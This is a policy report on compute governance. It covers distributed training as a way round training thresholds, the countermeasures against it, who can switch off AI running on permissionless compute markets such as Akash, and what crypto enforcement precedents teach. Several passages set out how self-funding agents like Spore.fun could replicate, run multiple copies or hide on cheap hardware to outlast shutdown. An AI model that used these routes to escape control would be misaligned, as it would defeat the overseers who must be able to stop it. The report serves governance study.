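*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold using only sites too small to require registration, though at a higher cost than in a single data centre. Rahman also works at MIRI, so the criticism comes from someone who wants such limits to succeed. The paper also rates six countermeasures.

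| Countermeasure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else | Does Rahman recommend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
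| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

A chip registry works well against developers who spread out a training run, because a spread-out run is less efficient and so needs more chips. Each extra chip is another chance to detect the run through the registry. The registry's main gap is old hardware that cannot support location checks.

Registering sites by memory matters because every site has to hold all or part of the model. A memory limit forces the developer to train a smaller model or divide it between sites, which is slower. Rahman estimates that the limit would raise the cost of an illegal run of 10^25 operations by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Rahman presents the limit as an amendment to the draft agreement, but the agreement's published definition already includes the same limit of 1,280 gigabytes.

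More sites also require more buyers, installers and technicians, any of whom could report the project. Rahman points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Rahman reports has passed the Senate, would offer similar rewards for exposing chip smuggling, and another such scheme could cover illegal training. That scheme would do less against a foreign government's project, because its staff would be harder to reach and protect.

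Inspecting one small site could yield evidence that leads to the rest. But newer training methods can survive the loss of a site, so inspectors would need to visit all the suspected sites at about the same time. Investigators could also look for unusual purchases, as banks do to detect money laundering, because the hardware for a large run costs many millions of dollars.

Effective caps on internet speed would hinder a distributed training run, but Rahman sees no practical way to keep a well-funded developer from getting a fast connection, and capping everyone's speed would be intolerable. Traffic monitoring can't reliably identify training because most traffic is encrypted, so an observer sees only how much data moves and where it goes.

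### How far to trust the simulation

Covenant-72B, the largest real run of this kind, already reached about half of the draft agreement's limit, so the claim that a distributed run could exceed 10^24 requires little extrapolation, but the claim about 10^26 requires a great deal. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies training in parallel, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the general finding robust but acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the exact figures above 10^26.

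Some of the simulation's assumptions favour the developer, namely that it has enough good training data, that all its sites finish each round together, and that it can keep the project secret for up to two years. A long run gives whistleblowers and investigators more time to expose it, although Rahman finds that six months would be enough to pass the thresholds. Covenant-72B's reported 94.5% computing time is also treated as confirmation of the simulation's predictions, despite the doubts about that figure described in the previous section.

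Other assumptions may be too cautious, since distributed training is improving and large companies are working on it. The simulation is good evidence that small sites are a loophole, but it does not reliably predict what the largest illegal run would cost.

### Would anyone get away with it?

Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication training does not reduce the number of chips a run needs. This is a strong argument that a limit of 10^26 operations could be enforced, because a run of that size takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, and few organisations could collect that many without a manufacturer, bank or customs officer noticing. The argument is much weaker for a limit of 10^24 operations, because so few chips are needed. A run of that size takes about 290 H100s for the same period, before any losses from spreading them out, and renting those at $2 an hour each would cost about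 $1.4 million.

They also expect the largest companies to stay ahead. Under today's laws this helps regulators, who can concentrate on a few firms with known addresses. But under a ban, the stricter the limit, the more a developer could gain by secretly breaking it. If Google and OpenAI obeyed a limit of 10^24, for example, anyone who secretly trained with 10^25 could pull ahead of them, at least in training computation.

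An open network is a poor way to hide a training run that exceeds a legal limit. Covenant AI had to advertise its run to attract contributors, who posted the locations of their updates on a public blockchain. An inspector with suitable hardware could have joined. A secret run would more likely use sites that one organisation controls, which would make it distributed but not permissionless. Ordinary investigators could then start with that organisation's managers, employees and bank accounts.

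With a good chip registry and inspections, a limit near 10^26 therefore looks enforceable against private companies, even if some try to spread out their training. At 10^24, a determined state or a well-funded group would have a fair chance of finishing a run undetected. The draft agreement might still slow AI development greatly, because most large companies would obey the law. But its purpose is to prevent even one dangerous system, and its checks are not yet good enough to guarantee that.

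### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Scher and colleagues do not expect countries to accept the whole agreement at once. They outline a path that starts with a joint US-Chinese declaration, early tracking of chips and research on verification. The two governments would then set up secure communication channels, tell each other where their data centres are and give notice of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only after taking these steps.

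By late 2026 the two governments had taken a few of the early steps. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its own account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

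US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement from the talks included that promise, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). None of these accounts describes a limit on training, a declaration of chips or a right to inspect. An incident channel could help in a crisis, but it relies on each country to report its own problems.

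On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a broader call, asking countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Independent oversight could include verification, but the call does not oblige any country to admit inspectors. If governments agreed on a framework by November 2027, they would have to rely at first on chip records, visits and whistleblowers, since built-in chip controls are unlikely to be widespread before 2032.

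## Who can stop an AI system on a permissionless compute market?

The owner of a machine can stop any AI system running on it, even if the customer is anonymous. But on an open market the customer can rent another machine within minutes, so one owner's refusal may achieve little. Customers on a decentralised compute market each rent chips for their own purposes, whereas Covenant-72B's contributors pooled their chips to train one shared model. These markets are much better suited to running finished models than to training large ones.

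### Renting a server on Akash

Akash is a market that keeps its orders and payments on a blockchain. Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, a guide for customers, describes a rental that takes a few minutes to arrange:

1. The customer posts an order stating the hardware needed and the highest acceptable price. The customer also pays at least about $5 into escrow, an account that the network's software controls.
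2. Chip owners who can fill the order make bids, usually within two minutes.
3. The customer accepts a bid, and the blockchain records a lease at that price.
4. The customer sends detailed instructions, called a manifest, directly to the chip owner. The owner's machine downloads the software and typically starts it within a minute.
5. The escrow account pays the owner about every six seconds, each time the blockchain adds a batch of entries.

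The lease lasts until the customer or the owner closes it, or the escrow runs out. The customer gets back any unspent money.

An H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). At that price, a server with eight H100s costs $18.80 an hour, or about three cents every six seconds, and a $5 deposit would last 16 minutes.

None of the steps in the guide is an identity check. Different parties learn different things about the customer.

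| Who | What they can learn |
|---|---|
| Anyone who reads the blockchain | The customer's account, the hardware ordered, the bids, the chip owner's account, the price and the length of the lease |
| The chip owner | The same, plus which software the customer runs and which internet addresses it contacts |
| The payment company, if the customer pays by card | The cardholder's name and the amount |

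A customer who pays in tokens can stay anonymous to everyone on the market, although the exchange that sold the tokens may know who bought them.

Akash Network's documentation is inconsistent about who can see the manifest, which shows what software a customer is running. The *Architectural Overview* describes it as a public document on the blockchain, which a regulator could read without asking anyone. The customer guide, which is more specific, describes it as going only to the chip owner.

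The owner could also read the machine's memory, unless the customer used a secure enclave. Akash offers enclaves, but a company statement copied on the job site Simplify (*Akash Network*) describes attestation as still in development. Until it is ready, customers have no built-in way to confirm that an enclave is genuine.

### How large are the markets?

Akash is tiny by the standards of commercial AI. In June 2026, AMBCrypto (2026) reported 61 active chip owners and 217 available chips, based on a public statistics site. *Akash Network AKT* (2026), a post on a personal blog, found 249 chips in the network's data that month, 119 of them in use. Akash Network claimed more than 1,000 chips for 2025, but that total may include chips that their owners had since withdrawn.

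The June counts rely on data from Akash's own system, so payments are a useful check. TokenPost, citing the research firm Messari, reported that chip owners earned $253,250 from leases in the first quarter of 2026, 45% less than in the previous quarter. At $2.35 an hour, that would rent about 50 H100s around the clock. Owners could inflate the figure by renting their own machines, but they have little reason to understate it, so the payments support the lower counts.

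By 2024, xAI had built a single cluster of 100,000 chips, according to Decentralised.co's *Decentralised Compute*. That is about 400 times as many as Akash had in June 2026, and companies have built larger clusters since. Javed's (2026) *Q1 2026 Report*, written for Akash, announced that customers had spent more than $5 million since the network began. Renting 100,000 H100s would cost that much in less than a day.

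An episode at io.net is a good reason to distrust the far larger totals that other markets have claimed. The company had promised rewards to people who connected chips to its network, which gave them a reason to fake chips. Responding to critics who had noticed conflicting figures for the network's size, io.net's chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, said in April 2024 that about 1.8 million fake chips had tried to connect, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*.

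ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024) reported that io.net's active connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000 after a security update. Some of the missing chips were real, because honest owners also lost their connection until they restarted and updated their software. Io.net's chief strategy officer gave a more useful figure when he defended the company, writing that the network was serving "tens of thousands of compute hours per month". If he meant chip-hours, even 100,000 a month would keep only about 140 chips busy.

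Open networks can attract hardware even if their markets are small. Pearl, which launched in March 2026, pays people in tokens for doing the multiplications that AI relies on. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) estimated that Pearl used 7.7 million chip-hours a day, the equivalent of about 320,000 chips running continuously. Most were cheap chips such as the RTX 3060, a graphics card for video games, so the total is not comparable with a cluster of H100s.

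Pearl's promoters advertised this work as useful AI computation, but the study found that the chips were multiplying random numbers, which had no value to anyone outside the network. Meanwhile, average rental prices for such chips rose by 38% on vast.ai, a commercial rental site. Pearl shows that token payments can attract a great many chips even when those chips serve no customers.

### Why these markets suit running models

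Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. An open-weight model with one trillion parameters takes up 500 GB if a customer stores each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte. A server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB of memory, so the model fits on one machine, with 140 GB left for the working memory its conversations need.

Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If this model uses 32 billion, training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, or around 830 H100s running for 100 days. That is over three times as many chips as Akash had in June 2026, and their owners would also have to link them. A customer who only wants to run the model needs eight chips, which cost $451 a day.

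Serving the public takes more compute. Generating a token with this model takes about 64 billion operations, so eight H100s at 40% of their peak could in theory produce 50,000 tokens a second. In practice, reading the model from memory often slows the chips down, so 5,000 tokens a second is a safer rough assumption.

If a million people each used 5,000 tokens a day, the service would have to generate about 58,000 tokens a second on average. That would take 12 servers if demand were steady. If demand tripled at busy times, it would take 35 servers, or 280 chips, which is more than Akash's entire stock. An open market of this size can therefore host a model this large for a private assistant or a small business, but not for a popular chatbot.

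Some people already use these chips to serve models to others. According to Javed, the AkashML service was handling 1.7 billion tokens a day in early 2026. Four of the servers above could generate that many at the assumed speed. For this part of the business, customers reached AkashML through OpenRouter, an ordinary company that passes requests to many model providers.

Running large models on home computers is harder. In February 2026, Akash began letting people offer home machines with an RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming card (Akash, 2026). An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, so the trillion-parameter model would need at least 21 of them. Most language models produce one token at a time, and each token would have to pass through all 21 machines. If sending data from one machine to the next over the internet took 20 milliseconds, a user would get about two tokens a second.

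New designs may reduce this delay. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, describe a system that produces a whole passage of text in each pass through the machines. Their start-up tested it with models of up to 75.8 billion parameters on three machines with data-centre chips, connected over the public internet. The test measured whether a model of that size could run, but not whether its answers were good, so it is weak evidence that a network of households could serve a model as capable as the one above.

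### Who can switch it off?

The chip owner has the most direct control. Akash Network's *Akash Provider FAQ and Guide* explains that when an owner closes a bid, the customer's application on that machine stops. A secure enclave can hide the work from the owner, but the owner can still cut the power.

Investigators who know the customer's account can also find out which owner to ask, because the public lease record includes the owner's account. If they know only a harmful system's internet address, they can ask the internet provider for that address. Akash has 61 active owners, so an authority could contact them all. That would be much harder on a market with thousands of home computers in different countries.

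Internet companies can also intervene. A data centre or internet provider can disconnect the machine, which stops the service at least until the customer moves it. A domain registrar can withdraw the web address through which users reach the service, which makes it harder to find but doesn't stop it.

Payment companies can sometimes stop a system too, depending on the market's design. Akash Network reported that customers spent $806,726 in USDC and 1.9 million of Akash's own tokens, AKT, in 2025. USDC is a stablecoin, a token whose issuer promises to exchange it for a dollar. The issuer can freeze the tokens in a particular account, which would stop a customer who had no other way to pay.

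Akash has since made this control less useful. According to its current guide, customers pay with a credit called ACT, which they get by destroying AKT or paying by card. Payments to chip owners therefore no longer depend on a stablecoin issuer, although card companies and token exchanges can still refuse to serve someone. Akash also has a "circuit breaker" that pauses the creation of new ACT, but it affects all customers, and they can keep their software running during a pause by adding AKT.

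The people who run the project can change the market itself. *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Akash's token holders voted overwhelmingly in November 2026 to move the network from its own blockchain to Solana. They could presumably also vote to exclude an account or require identity checks. But a vote is slow compared with a rental that takes five minutes, and an excluded customer could open a new account or use another market.

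A website that hosts an open-weight model can delete its copy, but this does not affect anyone who has already downloaded the model. If the software on the rented machine instead queries a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, the model's developer can cut off the account immediately, wherever the machine is. This may be the strongest control, but it does not work on a customer who uses open weights.

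There is little public evidence of chip owners or networks removing an AI system because of what it was doing. Akash's guide says owners can close leases but calls this rare. The clearest case of a network removing participants is at io.net, and it involved suppliers of fake chips rather than customers. Io.net's staff identified and blocked them over several days, so the company evidently had more control than the word "decentralised" suggests. It is still unknown how well owners and networks would cope with a customer who kept coming back.

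### Hu and Rong's two gaps

Hu and Rong argue that a legal order works only if the authorities can identify someone to address, have legal power over that person, and can see whether they obey, and if that person can change the system. These conditions can be hard to meet on an open network, where customers can use anonymous accounts, enclaves can hide the work, and the machines may be in many countries.

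Hu and Rong call the lack of anyone responsible for a system an *accountability gap*, which could arise if someone anonymously launched a modified open-weight model on rented chips. If a known person is unable to stop the system, they call this an *incapacitation gap*. Their main precedent for this is Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service that kept running after a court sentenced one of its founders to prison.

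Ordinary regulation could fail if a court has no one to fine for an AI agent's actions, or if no one can switch the agent off. An AI agent is a system that takes actions on its own, such as making payments. Some legal scholars have proposed that every agent should belong to a company with human owners. This would give a court someone to fine, but the owners might still have no way to switch off the agent.

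Gaps in control can exist even if no part of the system is completely decentralised. An agent might combine an open-weight model, free control software, a stranger's chips and its own token account. There may be nobody with power over the whole agent, even though somebody has power over each part.

### The Spore.fun agents

Hu and Rong's main example is Spore.fun. Developers at Phala, a network offering secure enclaves, launched the experiment in December 2024. Each agent used a language model, posted on social media, and held its own funds. It raised money by issuing a token that people could buy, and spent some of it on computing. If its token became valuable enough, the agent could launch altered copies of itself. Agents that failed to raise enough were supposed to shut down.

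According to Hu and Rong, the people who launched these agents could not inspect their work, seize their money or stop them. If so, both gaps would already exist in practice. But *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025), their own earlier field study, which they cite, gives a different account. It draws on more than 17,000 posts, many blockchain transactions and interviews with two of the core developers.

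That study describes a "kill switch" that let the developers shut down any agent at will. The developers also intervened to keep the experiment going, rewriting the launch procedure twice after automated traders wiped out one generation by buying new agents' tokens the moment they appeared. The social media platform X could suspend the agents' accounts, and Phala says its own servers host the agents.

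The agents did not spread far either. The experiment produced 13 descendants over four further generations, but by May 18, 2025, less than five months after launch, only the original agent was still running. Spore.fun shows that an agent can raise money, pay for its own computing and make copies without a person approving each step, but it does not show an incapacitation gap unless the developers later gave up their kill switch.

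The study also found a subtler loss of control. Two agents with identical code stored different conversations and, as a result, began to give opposite answers about whether people should help design their descendants. Users repeated an insult to another agent until it began using it. The developers could still switch the agents off, but they had not chosen this behaviour and could not have predicted it in detail.

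### Contracts persist, but models need a machine

Tornado Cash is a poor guide to how hard an AI system would be to stop. It consists of smart contracts that thousands of computers each store and run, so switching off a few computers makes no difference. A large language model takes far too much computation to run this way, so it needs particular machines, and it stops running when their owner turns them off. This is true even if the blockchain keeps an agent's money and payment rules out of a court's reach.

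*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) is a work of speculative design about what would happen if an agent's owner died. It describes a fictional technical standard from 2035 that would require every agent to have a human owner and an heir. Hu and Fangting argue that an agent that covers its own costs cannot die but "can only go bankrupt", and that anyone could revive it decades later by sending it money.

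On Akash, an agent's software stops and its lease closes as soon as the escrow runs out. Money alone would not restart the agent. A person or another program would also have to place a new order, resend the manifest and supply a saved copy of the agent's data, which the blockchain does not keep. Bankruptcy is therefore a more effective limit than Hu and Fangting suggest, although a well-prepared agent could keep backups elsewhere.

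The chip owner might also be able to take an agent's money. The secret key to the agent's account is stored in an enclave, and the owner might be able to extract it with an attack like TEE.fail.

The strongest objection is that an agent could run in several places at once. If one chip owner stopped a copy, another copy could rent chips to run a replacement. The authorities would then need many owners to act at about the same time, and some might be in countries that refused to help.

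These extra copies would be expensive for a very large model. Three copies of the trillion-parameter model would cost about $1,350 a day, almost half of what all of Akash's customers together paid chip owners per day in early 2026. Anyone watching the public lease records would notice a customer that size.

A small model would be much harder to spot. One with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on a single RTX 3090, a gaming card that rented on vast.ai for about 28 cents an hour, or less than $7 a day, in May 2026. The original Spore.fun agent had about $114,000 in its account in May 2025, enough to rent the card for 47 years at that price.

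Hu and Rong point out that authorities trying to control such systems can still turn to the companies that make enclaves, the communities that run blockchains, and the people who maintain the software. They also want rules built into the networks themselves. But the quickest way to stop a cheap agent running today is for the chip owner to end the lease. Somebody first has to notice the agent, work out whose machine it is on, and persuade the owner to act.

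## What have governments achieved against permissionless networks?

Governments have pushed machines out of a country and scared most users away from a service within weeks, but the networks they targeted kept running. The evidence comes from cryptocurrency, because there are few known attempts to remove AI systems from open networks. China tried to stop the machines that run Bitcoin. The United States imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program that hides where money came from. Those sanctions also put pressure on the companies that process Ethereum transactions.

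### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose ledger anyone can help maintain. Miners run specialised machines that guess answers to a numerical puzzle. Whoever finds an answer first adds the next batch of transactions to the ledger and earns new bitcoins. The hashrate is the number of guesses all miners together make each second, usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

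In May 2021 a committee of China's State Council called for a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining, and in June provinces such as Sichuan ordered power companies to stop supplying mines. A national notice in September barred new mines and told local governments to phase out existing ones. These orders targeted buildings, machines and electricity, so the ban is the closest precedent for policing AI chips.

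China had about half of the world's hashrate before the ban, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* reports that its share had already been falling for some time. The crackdown immediately reduced global hashrate, which fell to a low of 57.47 EH/s on June 27, 2021, about 70% below its level before the ban, according to Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). By December 21 it had almost fully recovered, to 193.64 EH/s, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248.11 EH/s.

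Single-day figures exaggerate the swings, because analysts infer the hashrate from how often miners solve Bitcoin's puzzle, which varies by chance. Bitcoin never stopped. Its software makes the puzzle easier when solutions come too slowly, so the remaining miners could keep the ledger going.

Many miners shipped their machines abroad. The Cambridge researchers track this with location data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their earnings. The shares they report imply these hashrates:

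| | August 2021 (EH/s) | January 2022 (EH/s) |
|---|---|---|
| World | 121 | 188 |
| United States | 43 | 71 |
| Kazakhstan | 22 | 25 |
| China | 0 | 40 |

On these numbers, more than half of the recovery between August and January took place in China, where mining was illegal. The reported Chinese hashrate went from zero in August to 30 EH/s in September. The Cambridge researchers doubt that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites within a month. They think it more likely that a good share of Chinese miners never stopped, and at first hid their location behind foreign proxy servers. Distant proxies add delay, which costs miners money, so the miners had a reason to switch back to local ones once they felt safe.

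Miners hid by using off-grid electricity and scattering their machines over many small sites. The researchers acknowledge that the location data are imperfect. The data show sizeable mining in Germany and Ireland, where the researchers know of no significant mines. But miners had little reason to pretend to be in China, so the Chinese figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

One of the best mining machines of the time used about 30 joules per trillion guesses. At that efficiency, the 40 EH/s that went undetected or unpunished would take roughly 1.2 gigawatts, more than 30 times the power used by the 29,000 H100s that could do a 10^26-operation training run in 100 days. A state with extensive control over its power companies either couldn't find all this mining or didn't try very hard. The data don't show which, and some local officials may have tolerated it.

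The ban also moved problems abroad. Kazakhstan took in many of the departing miners, then suffered power outages, raised taxes on mining and began cracking down on unregistered miners. The Cambridge researchers cite a study that found the move made Bitcoin's environmental footprint worse.

### Sanctions on Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts, used mostly on Ethereum. Anyone can read Ethereum's ledger, so a person who knows your account can see every payment you make. Tornado Cash breaks the connection between two accounts:

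1. A user pays a fixed sum, such as 1 ETH (a unit of Ethereum's own currency), into a pool, along with a code calculated from a secret number.
2. Other users pay the same sum into the same pool.
3. Later, the first user submits a zero-knowledge proof. This shows that the sender knows the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one.
4. The contract checks the proof and pays 1 ETH to a new account.

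If the pool holds 1,000 deposits from different people, an observer with no other clues has a one in a thousand chance of guessing whose money came out. The protection therefore depends on the number of depositors. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to alter the contracts.

Criminals also used Tornado Cash. After a North Korean group stole more than $600 million from a blockchain project called Ronin in 2022, it moved stolen tokens through the service, according to *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned Tornado Cash, alleging that people had laundered more than $7 billion through it. The sanctions barred Americans from any dealings with its contracts. OFAC had never before sanctioned a program of this kind.

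Use of Tornado Cash fell immediately after the sanctions listing. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) compared average activity before the listing with activity after it, up to December 2023. Weekly transactions on Ethereum fell by 72%, and weekly deposits fell from about 1,184 to 307. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) found a drop of more than 90% within a month on Ethereum and on each of two other blockchains. Its baseline was the busier period shortly before the listing, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

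The contracts still worked as before, but the services around them changed. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline, some exchanges blocked payments linked to the service, and major wallets (the apps people use to manage their accounts) disabled access or displayed warnings. Some companies that pass transactions on to the blockchains refused to handle those involving Tornado Cash. Use fell almost as far on the two blockchains with weaker American ties, and Cristodaro and colleagues suggest this is because the same wallets serve all three.

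### Was Tornado Cash still useful?

The two studies disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that balances recovered after an initial rush to withdraw, and that every pool except the one for 100 ETH deposits held more on average than before. Cristodaro and colleagues describe something closer to a bank run, in which the Ethereum pools fell from over 200,000 ETH to less than a third of their earlier value within 18 months and kept shrinking.

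Cristodaro and colleagues' own totals fit the New York Fed study better. They counted 40,088 deposits into the 100 ETH pool and 38,794 withdrawals up to June 2025, which leaves 1,294 deposits, or 129,400 ETH. Adding the smaller pools brings the total to about 148,000 ETH, well below the peak but far more than a third of it. The 1 ETH pool still held 2,944 deposits, enough to give a careful user considerable anonymity.

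Sanctions therefore drove away most users without making the service useless to the rest. Neither study shows how much money laundering stopped. Cristodaro and colleagues point out that users may have moved to services they couldn't observe, and nobody had a similar unsanctioned mixer for comparison. Honest users, who had the most to lose from breaking the law, quite possibly left in greater numbers than thieves did.

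### Code that nobody owns

In September 2022, six Ethereum users sued the Treasury over the sanctions. A district court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, but the Fifth Circuit appeals court overturned the ruling on November 26, 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law lets the government block foreigners' "property", and the court held that unchangeable smart contracts are not property under that law (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*).

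Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) explains the appeals court's reasoning. An owner can control a thing and keep others from using it, but nobody could do either with these contracts, not even the people who wrote them. The district court had compared the contracts to a vending machine, which also does business without a person present, but the appeals court replied that a vending machine has an owner.

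The Treasury did not appeal. It removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on March 21, 2025, citing "novel legal and policy issues", according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. It then argued that the removal made the case moot. The plaintiffs objected because they wanted a binding judgment. In April, the district court ruled the listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

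The decision is limited in scope. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* notes that the court distinguished these contracts from contracts that somebody can still change, and did not decide whether the government could list Tornado Cash as an organisation. The court also interpreted only one statute, which Congress could amend.

Cristodaro and colleagues found that users had not returned in any real numbers to any of the three blockchains by June 2025, despite the victory in court. The effects of a ban can evidently outlast its legal basis. The data end only three months after the delisting, however, so it is too early to call the damage permanent.

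### Prosecuting the developers

Prosecutors charged developers of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. He left custody under electronic monitoring in February 2025 while he prepared an appeal. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. Storm asked the judge in September 2025 to throw out the conviction.

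Tornado Cash's code kept running after Pertsev was imprisoned, which is why Hu and Rong use it as their precedent for an incapacitation gap. But governments also care whether people use the code, and the sanctions drove most users away. Prosecutions may discourage other developers from giving up control of their software, though neither study of Tornado Cash measured this.

Mixers with an operator are easier targets. Bitcoin Fog took customers' coins and sent back different ones. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction of its operator, Roman Sterlingov, as Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reported. Customers of such a service depend on the operator to pay out, whereas Tornado Cash's users could still withdraw their money while both founders faced prison.

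### Which companies excluded the transactions

Several parties usually handle an Ethereum transaction before it becomes permanent. A builder gathers transactions into a block. A company acting as a relay passes the builder's offer to a proposer, whom the software picks at random to add the next block. The proposer normally takes the highest-paying offer without seeing the transactions in the block. Thousands of other computers, called nodes, then check the block.

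After the 2022 listing, several relays announced that they would follow the sanctions. The share of blocks from these relays fell from 80% in November 2022 to 27% by May 2023, according to The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%* (2023). By then, more than 60% of potential proposers were using relays that excluded nothing.

The pressure then shifted to builders. Brownworth and colleagues found that builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped including Tornado Cash transactions after the district court upheld the sanctions in August 2023. In December, CoinDesk's *Ethereum's 'Censorship' Problem Is Getting Worse* (2023) reported that four of the five biggest builders were excluding sanctioned transactions. The relay and builder figures measure different things, so they can't be read as a single trend. But they suggest that companies respond to legal clarity, since many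 builders changed course only after a court confirmed that the sanctions applied to smart contracts.

Sanctioned transactions still went through, but more slowly. *SoK* (2022), a survey of Ethereum's block market, found that they waited a median of 14.93 seconds, compared with 8.87 for ordinary transactions. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (Heimbach, Kiffer and colleagues, 2023) found that every relay that promised to comply with sanctions let some sanctioned transactions through, though far fewer than other relays did.

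Simple arithmetic explains why partial exclusion achieves so little. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. If a share s of blocks excludes a transaction, the average wait for a block that accepts it is:

wait = 12 ÷ (1 − s) seconds

The wait is one minute at 80% exclusion, just under two minutes at 89%, and only 20 minutes at 99%, so exclusion becomes a real barrier only when almost everyone takes part.

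By late 2023 that point was close. Titan Builder, which had produced about 11% of Ethereum's blocks since it started that February, handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that went through large builders. Brownworth and colleagues' estimates imply that after the court ruling, the share of blocks with Tornado Cash transactions fell only about an eighth below its trend, and that it would have fallen about two-thirds below without Titan and one smaller builder that kept including them. The researchers reasonably call this resistance fragile, although other small builders could also have carried the transactions.

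The two largest proposers, companies that added about 40% of blocks, kept accepting blocks with Tornado Cash transactions even though those blocks earned them 15% to 23% less in fees. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the motive was philosophical rather than financial. They found no sign that nodes rejected such blocks, a step that would have risked splitting Ethereum into two rival ledgers.

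Ethereum's developers are now planning a rule that would make it harder to exclude transactions. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) tested a version that requires each block to include transactions the previous one left out. In a replay of 214,600 blocks from September 2025, the paper found missing transactions for the rule to restore in 38% of blocks, and the rule restored them every time. Tornado Cash was off the sanctions list by then, so most of these omissions probably had other causes, but the same rule would block a future attempt to enforce sanctions through builders. Public pressure on a network's companies can thus lead its developers to remove those companies' discretion over which transactions to include.

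### How AI differs from mining

Mining is in some ways easier to hide than AI training. Each mining machine works alone and sends little data, so an owner can split a mine into a hundred small ones without losing any output. When AI training is split across sites, each site usually needs enough memory for the whole model, as well as data and regular updates from the other sites. AI chips also cost several times as much as a typical mining machine, and investigators could start tracing them from Nvidia's sales records.

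These differences make it more plausible that a government could find a large illegal training run than that China could find every miner. They don't apply to running a small model, because one gaming card at home can do that without partner sites and draws less power than a single mining machine.

Mining machines have no other use, so when China banned mining, their owners had to sell, export or hide them. AI chips have many legal uses, so the owner of a cluster could obey a ban on large training runs and still earn money from the hardware. Compliance would therefore cost less than it did for miners. But inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing, because running AI chips, unlike a running mine in China, are not in themselves evidence of a crime.

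The most important difference between cryptocurrency mining and AI training is that a training run has to stay hidden only until it finishes, which favours people who break the rules. A mine earns money only while it operates, so each day gives the police another chance to find it, and a raid ends the income. If inspectors arrive the day after a 100-day training run ends, the developer may already have copied the model elsewhere. Anyone who uses an open-weight model needs only a downloaded copy, so there is no training run for inspectors to find.

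Delay matters more with AI than with Bitcoin. China's mining ban set the whole Bitcoin network back by about six months, and delaying a dangerous AI training run by that long would count as a success if delay was the aim. But a developer who regularly saved copies of the model could move the run to another country and continue from the last copy. The miners' departure for the United States and Kazakhstan suggests that this would happen if only one country imposed a limit and machines could leave it freely. If the United States and China agreed to a limit together, far fewer places would have enough chips to continue the run.

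### Which crypto lessons apply to AI

The collapse in Tornado Cash's use shows that governments can make a permissionless network much less popular by acting on websites, wallets and exchanges. AI has similar intermediaries, such as the sites that host open-weight models and the services that pass requests on to them. Pressure on these companies could greatly reduce the use of a harmful model. But losing users would not make the model work worse for those who remain, as it does with a mixer, so scaring off ordinary users would do little to stop one determined attacker.

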